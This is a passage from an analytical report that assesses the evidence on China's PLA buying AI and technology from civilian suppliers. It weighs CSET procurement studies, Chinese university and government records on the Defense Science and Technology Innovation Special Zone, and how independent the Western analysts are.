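Nontraditional vendors, two-thirds of which were founded after 2010, won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. This is the best evidence in these studies that the PLA has opened some of its purchasing to companies outside the state arms industry. CSET says it is unclear whether military-civil fusion policies are responsible. China's technology sector grew quickly in the same years and might have produced many of these suppliers without them.

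The "nontraditional" label also does not rule out state ties. CSET applied it to companies that did not describe themselves as owned by or affiliated with the state, and acknowledged that many of them almost certainly have less visible state ties. For example, Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying a complete weapon. But its founder had been a deputy director at a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial-level governments invested in it.

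CSET also argues that nontraditional vendors compete well. They won 61 percent of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, about the same as research institutions (61 percent) and state-owned enterprises (63 percent). This comparison is weaker than it looks because it includes only organizations that had already won at least twice, which leaves out companies that kept bidding and never won. Each notice also lists no more than three bidders. The percentages therefore would not show whether newcomers fail more often than state companies.

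Several organizations that helped run the Zone's contests appear among the later suppliers. The Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which co-organized the December 2019 contest, won five AI contracts in 2023 and 2024. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which co-organized the drone-docking contest, won 15. Both institutions are leading centers of AI research with many other routes into military work, so the Zone did not necessarily lead to those contracts.

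The 2025 study does not name the Zone. It covers only announcements of winning bids and single-supplier purchases, so it would include a research grant only if the PLA had published the award in one of those forms. Even then, CSET's categories would not identify the money as the Zone's.

### The PLA's AI requests in 2023 and 2024

The most recent study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), examines what the PLA asked for before it chose suppliers. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, including tenders, requests for price quotations and notices of planned purchases. The researchers translated the requests with a language model, then read a large subset by hand, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

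The requests cover a wide range of uses. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many were for finding ships and submarines, and others were for tools to make or detect deepfakes. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons systems. Most of the requests they reviewed had relatively small budgets, and many had deadlines of only three to six months, which suggested to them that the PLA was experimenting and building prototypes.

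Those deadlines are shorter than the 12 months that the rapid response teams usually allowed between 2018 and 2020. But the teams often wanted hardware such as motors, sonar and aircraft, while the later study concentrated on information systems, which can take less time to deliver. The shorter deadlines therefore don't show that the PLA has become two or three times faster. Similarly, algorithms appear throughout the 2026 study because the researchers selected AI-related requests, so it can't explain why de La Bruyère found so few algorithms.

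Many requests also required bidders to have operated for at least three years. This excludes the youngest companies and so works against the PLA's search for new partners. Probasco and colleagues contrast this requirement with American and NATO programs that work directly with startups.

The study does not count requests by type of technology or military task, because many documents were too vague or fitted several categories. It also does not show whether the requests led to working products. Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests would not give a success rate, since CSET did not match the two sets and a single purchase can produce more than one notice. Other researchers cannot easily check the translations, because the original requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

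The study's method and conclusions do not involve the Zone. Some of the small, experimental projects may resemble work that the Zone would support, and the documents could include a Zone call if the PLA had published it as a procurement notice. But the researchers did not sort the requests by program, so any link to the Zone would rest on resemblance alone.

### Why these figures give no budget for the Zone

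De La Bruyère describes the rapid response teams as a relatively small program in funding, staff and projects, but gives no amounts. The paper does not describe the size of the Zone. Clay reports that a rapid response group manages the Zone, but a small office can manage a large fund, so the size of the teams is a poor guide to the size of the Zone.

The CSET totals don't provide useful limits on the Zone's spending either. That spending could exceed the $535.5 million in published awards, because the Zone may pay for work that never appears in award notices and its contests have covered more than AI. The 185 billion yuan figure is a rough upper limit for all of China's defense research in 2018, which is far too broad to help estimate one program's spending.

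Estimating the Zone's budget would require at least the number of projects it funds and the typical size of a grant. None of these studies gives either number.

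## How well do the Chinese-language sources support the conclusions?

Chinese-language sources provide good support for the analysts' claims about the PLA's aims and announced programs, but much less evidence about money spent or weapons produced. Evidence on the Special Zone is especially thin. Neither Clay nor de La Bruyère gives the Zone's Chinese name, so readers can't look it up from their work alone. A Chinese university does use the name in a research project record, which supports Clay's view that the Zone funds research.

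### What each type of document can prove

The analysts rely on several kinds of Chinese document:

| Type | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and state media | What leaders want, and what they want others to believe | Whether programs work as described |
| Policy plans | Official priorities and the bodies responsible | Whether those bodies carried out the plan |
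| Local government notices | That a city offered support, and on what terms | How much it paid out |
| Calls for proposals | That a funder wanted certain research | Who won, and whether the research succeeded |
| Procurement notices | What a buyer asked for, or which supplier it chose | Whether the product arrived and worked |
| Researchers' grant listings | That a scientist reports a project from a named funder | Often the subject, and nearly always the result |

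Kania's 2023 testimony relies heavily on Xinhua, the PLA Daily and other official media in its 88 endnotes, and one figure shows the risk of doing so. In 2018, a state-run newspaper reported that China's first domestically built aircraft carrier had a military-civil fusion "rate" of nearly 80 percent. Kania repeats the number but says in an endnote that the source does not explain how it was calculated. The rate could refer to suppliers, parts or money.

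Plans are more precise about priorities, but some important plans are secret. Kania notes that the government had not released the full text of its 2018 outline for military-civil fusion, which reportedly created a formal framework for the strategy.

Local notices often mix military needs with a city's own economic plans. In *深圳市国防科技工业办公室关于征集2023年度国防领域技术攻关项目需求的通知* (2022), Shenzhen's defense industry office (深圳市国防科工办) asked local organizations which defense technologies they needed to develop. Artificial intelligence is listed first among eight fields, but the office chose the fields partly to match industries that Shenzhen was already promoting, so their order is poor evidence of what the PLA wants most. In a separate call, the office offered up to 30 million yuan per project, payable in stages as the work met its milestones, so a project that failed early would have received much less.

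Calls for proposals can show in detail what the military wanted and roughly what it would pay, but not whether anyone built it. One call that Northwest University (2018) circulated sought ways to model machines closely tied to software and offered up to 500,000 yuan for each of five projects. Zhejiang Gongshang University's *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）*, a list of open calls for early-stage equipment research, includes an eye-tracking control for soldiers in urban special operations. The funder offered one team up to 2 million yuan over 24 months for a prototype that responded correctly at least 90 percent of the time.

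### A Zone project in a university's records

The clearest Chinese-language reference to the Zone is a project listing on a staff page at the China University of Mining and Technology. A note identifies it as a 军委科技委国防科技创新特区项目, a Special Zone project of the Science and Technology Commission. The university classes the project, from its School of Information and Control Engineering, as basic research. The project began in August 2021 and was due to end in June 2023, but the recorded completion date is January 2024. Asterisks replace the title, and the page doesn't list a funding amount. The entries before and after it concern optical-fiber gas sensors, which suggests the researcher's field but doesn't establish the subject of this project.

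The listing connects the Zone's Chinese name to the Commission and to a specific research project, whereas Clay could only write that the Zone "appears" to fund research. The project began ten months after Clay's article, so the Zone was still active in the second half of 2021. However, a single project doesn't show how large the program is.

A few searches for the Zone's Chinese name found no research papers acknowledging the Zone and no university notices of its calls for proposals. Search engines match long Chinese names loosely, and some scientists may prefer not to name a military funder in print, so such papers may well exist.

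Other universities list projects from the Commission without mentioning the Zone, and some of these records are inconsistent or incomplete. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *中央军委科技委项目-子课题* (2025) lists 300,000 yuan for a researcher's part of a larger project. It marks the work as in progress but gives an end date of December 2021. Central South University lists a project with a code instead of a title and an amount of "300.0" without a unit. If the unit is 10,000 yuan, as at Xi'an Jiaotong, the grant was worth 3 million yuan.

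Patents could in principle link grants to results. Peking University's *关于落实《建立财政资助科研项目形成专利的声明制度实施方案》的通知* (2024) describes a rule from six state and military bodies, among them the Equipment Development Department. Researchers who apply for a patent based on certain state-funded work, including defense projects, must declare the project's name and number. The government uses these declarations internally and does not publish them for now, so Chinese officials may be able to trace a defense grant to an invention when foreign analysts cannot.

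### Tracing the rapid response teams

The rapid response teams are a useful test of the sourcing because Kania, Clay and de La Bruyère all describe them but differ on two points.

Kania writes that the Commission launched the unit in 2017. The endnote gives the title of a notice about applying for the unit's projects, but no date or publisher. Kania's next endnote cites a March 18, 2018 story on the Chinese news site Sina, with a headline announcing that the country's first rapid response team had started work in Shenzhen. De La Bruyère dates the first team to 2018, citing an introduction to it that the Shenzhen party committee's military-civil fusion office published on April 11 that year. The first seven technology requests in de La Bruyère's appendix are also dated April 11, 2018.

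The Shenzhen team had started by March 18, 2018, and was asking for technology within a month. Kania's own source supports this. The Commission could still have formally created the group in 2017 and opened the Shenzhen office later, so both dates could be right. A dated copy of the notice that Kania cites might settle the question. For now, 2018 is the better date for the first team, and the 2017 date rests on a document whose date readers cannot see.

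The Chinese sources do less to establish who runs the Zone. Clay's article in The Diplomat says the rapid response group does, but cites no source. De La Bruyère's table lists the Zone's expert group as a partner in four of the teams' contests. This could be because the rapid response group manages the Zone and calls on its experts, or because two separate programs under the same Commission share the work of running contests. The mining university's listing doesn't help, because it mentions only the Commission.

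Nanchang Hangkong University's *各类科技项目信息指南* (2022), a guide to research funding, confirms that the Commission set up the rapid response group, but places the group under the "173 Plan", a defense research program, and does not mention the Zone. According to the guide, the group takes applications all year and looks for fast commercial solutions. The same entry describes a fund for basic research, mainly for scientists under 45, with grants of up to 3 million yuan and projects of up to three years.

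Clay's account of the Zone has the same odd combination. The group may handle applications for several of the Commission's programs, or the university's staff may have mistakenly merged two programs when compiling the guide. Either way, Clay's claim about the Zone's management remains unconfirmed.

De La Bruyère's evidence is easier to check, but only in part. The paper's reference list includes the teams' own notices for two of the four contests linked to the Zone, "Ground Sentinel" and "Unlimited Smart Communication-2020", but none for the other two. The appendix gives the 57 technology requests in English, without their Chinese titles or links, so a reader checking one must first guess its original wording.

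### One program, four English names

Clay calls the program the "National Defense S&T Special Innovation Zone". De La Bruyère's table uses three versions for what is almost certainly the same body:

- "National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone"
- "National Defense Technology Innovation Special Zone"
- "National Defense Technology Innovation Zone"

An exact search for one of these names would miss the others. The last is the most misleading because, without the word "special", it could easily be the name of a technology park.

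The names of the organizations around the Zone also vary. Clay's "Rapid Response Small Group", de La Bruyère's "Rapid Response Team" and Kania's "Agile Innovation Defense Unit" all refer to the same initiative. A reader who didn't know this could mistake one initiative for three and overestimate the evidence for a large Chinese effort. De La Bruyère also calls the Science and Technology Commission a "Committee".

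Chinese names cause the opposite problem, because the names of different bodies begin with the same words. The Zone (国防科技创新特区) shares its first six characters with the rapid response teams, the Commission's open house day, and the National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Research Institute (国防科技创新研究院), which belongs to the PLA's Academy of Military Science. According to Kania, the institute has centers for artificial intelligence, unmanned systems and "frontier cross-domain" technology, and recruits a growing number of civilians. It employs its own researchers, while the one known Zone project took place at a civilian university. A paper by the institute's scientists is therefore not evidence about the Zone.

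### What the open record leaves out

The public sources leave out secret projects, which may be the majority. Nanchang Hangkong University's guide counts 19 "open" research topics, 295 in class A and 89 in class B for one round of the fund it describes, so open topics make up less than 5 percent of the total. The guide does not define classes A and B for this fund, but in its entry on civilian space research, class A means classified. If the label means something similar here, a foreign analyst who read every public topic would still miss most of the fund's interests.

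The missing topics probably differ from the published ones, because funders have most reason to publish a topic when they need outside help and least reason when doing so would expose a weakness or a new weapon. As a result, public calls probably make the PLA look more dependent on civilians than it is.

Officials also have more reason to announce a new center or partnership than to report that it failed. Kania notes that there are many such announcements but that their results are harder to evaluate. Official media sometimes criticize the system, especially when leaders want to reform it. Kania attributes complaints about "institutional obstacles" in the defense industry to Chinese scholars, but the endnote cites a 2015 People's Daily article by Xu Dazhe, who then headed the state agency that oversees the industry. An official's admission of failure is in some ways stronger evidence than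 a scholar's, though Xu was also arguing for the agency's reforms. The article was more than seven years old when Kania testified and predates the Zone's known activity.

### How independent are the analysts?

The English-language authors are a fairly small, connected group. Kania was a research fellow at CSET in 2019. Clay worked for the Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. Kania's testimony relies on a study from that institute for the general problems of military-civil fusion and reproduces one of its charts. US Army funds supported the University of California research series in which Kania's and Cheung's 2018 briefs appeared.

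None of this shows that a funder changed a conclusion. These authors often stress China's failures, which would be surprising if they were only trying to alarm their sponsors. The funding may have affected which questions they asked more than how they answered them, since American defense organizations want to know about threats and about methods they could copy.

Shared sources are a bigger concern, because two analysts who rely on the same Chinese article together provide only one piece of evidence. Kania's 2023 estimate that China had dedicated tens of billions of yuan to military-civil fusion comes from a 2021 brief Kania wrote with Laskai, with more data available on request. Of the 11 works in de La Bruyère's reference list, four are Chinese sources and four are earlier pieces de La Bruyère wrote alone or with a colleague. Citing one's own work is normal in a small field, but it isn't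 independent confirmation.

Defenders of open-source research have a good reply to much of this. A public call has to describe what the funder wants accurately enough to attract suitable applicants, so it is hard to fake on a large scale. Kania similarly finds military-civil fusion "sometimes surprisingly transparent" because so many organizations need instructions to take part. Others can also check open sources, as the dispute over the teams' launch date shows, but the citations in this group of analyses often lack the detail needed to find the original.

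### Shrinking access and CSET's translations

In testimony in April 2023, Kania warned that restrictions on the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), China's main academic database, raised "urgent concerns". The testimony cited a Voice of America report from two weeks earlier that China would limit access to the database, which foreign universities had long used. It was too early to judge the effect. Losing access could hinder research on the Zone in particular, because Chinese papers usually name their funders and CNKI would be an obvious place to look for the Zone's grants.

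Some public traces have continued to appear since then. The China University of Mining and Technology lists a Commission-funded project that began in December 2025, but asterisks replace its title. The PLA's purchasing requests from 2023 and 2024, which CSET collected, are no longer online. Analysts therefore need to save Chinese pages when they find them so that others can check their work.

CSET's translations of Chinese policy documents, such as the Tianjin plan for military-civil fusion, are a partial remedy. They let people who don't read Chinese check an analyst's claims, and they remain available if the original disappears. But policy plans are mostly evidence of intentions. Translated plans are no substitute for the research papers in CNKI, and translators can only work on Zone documents that someone has already found. Kania recommended more money for the US government's own open-source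 work, arguing that policymakers were not making full use of what was already public.
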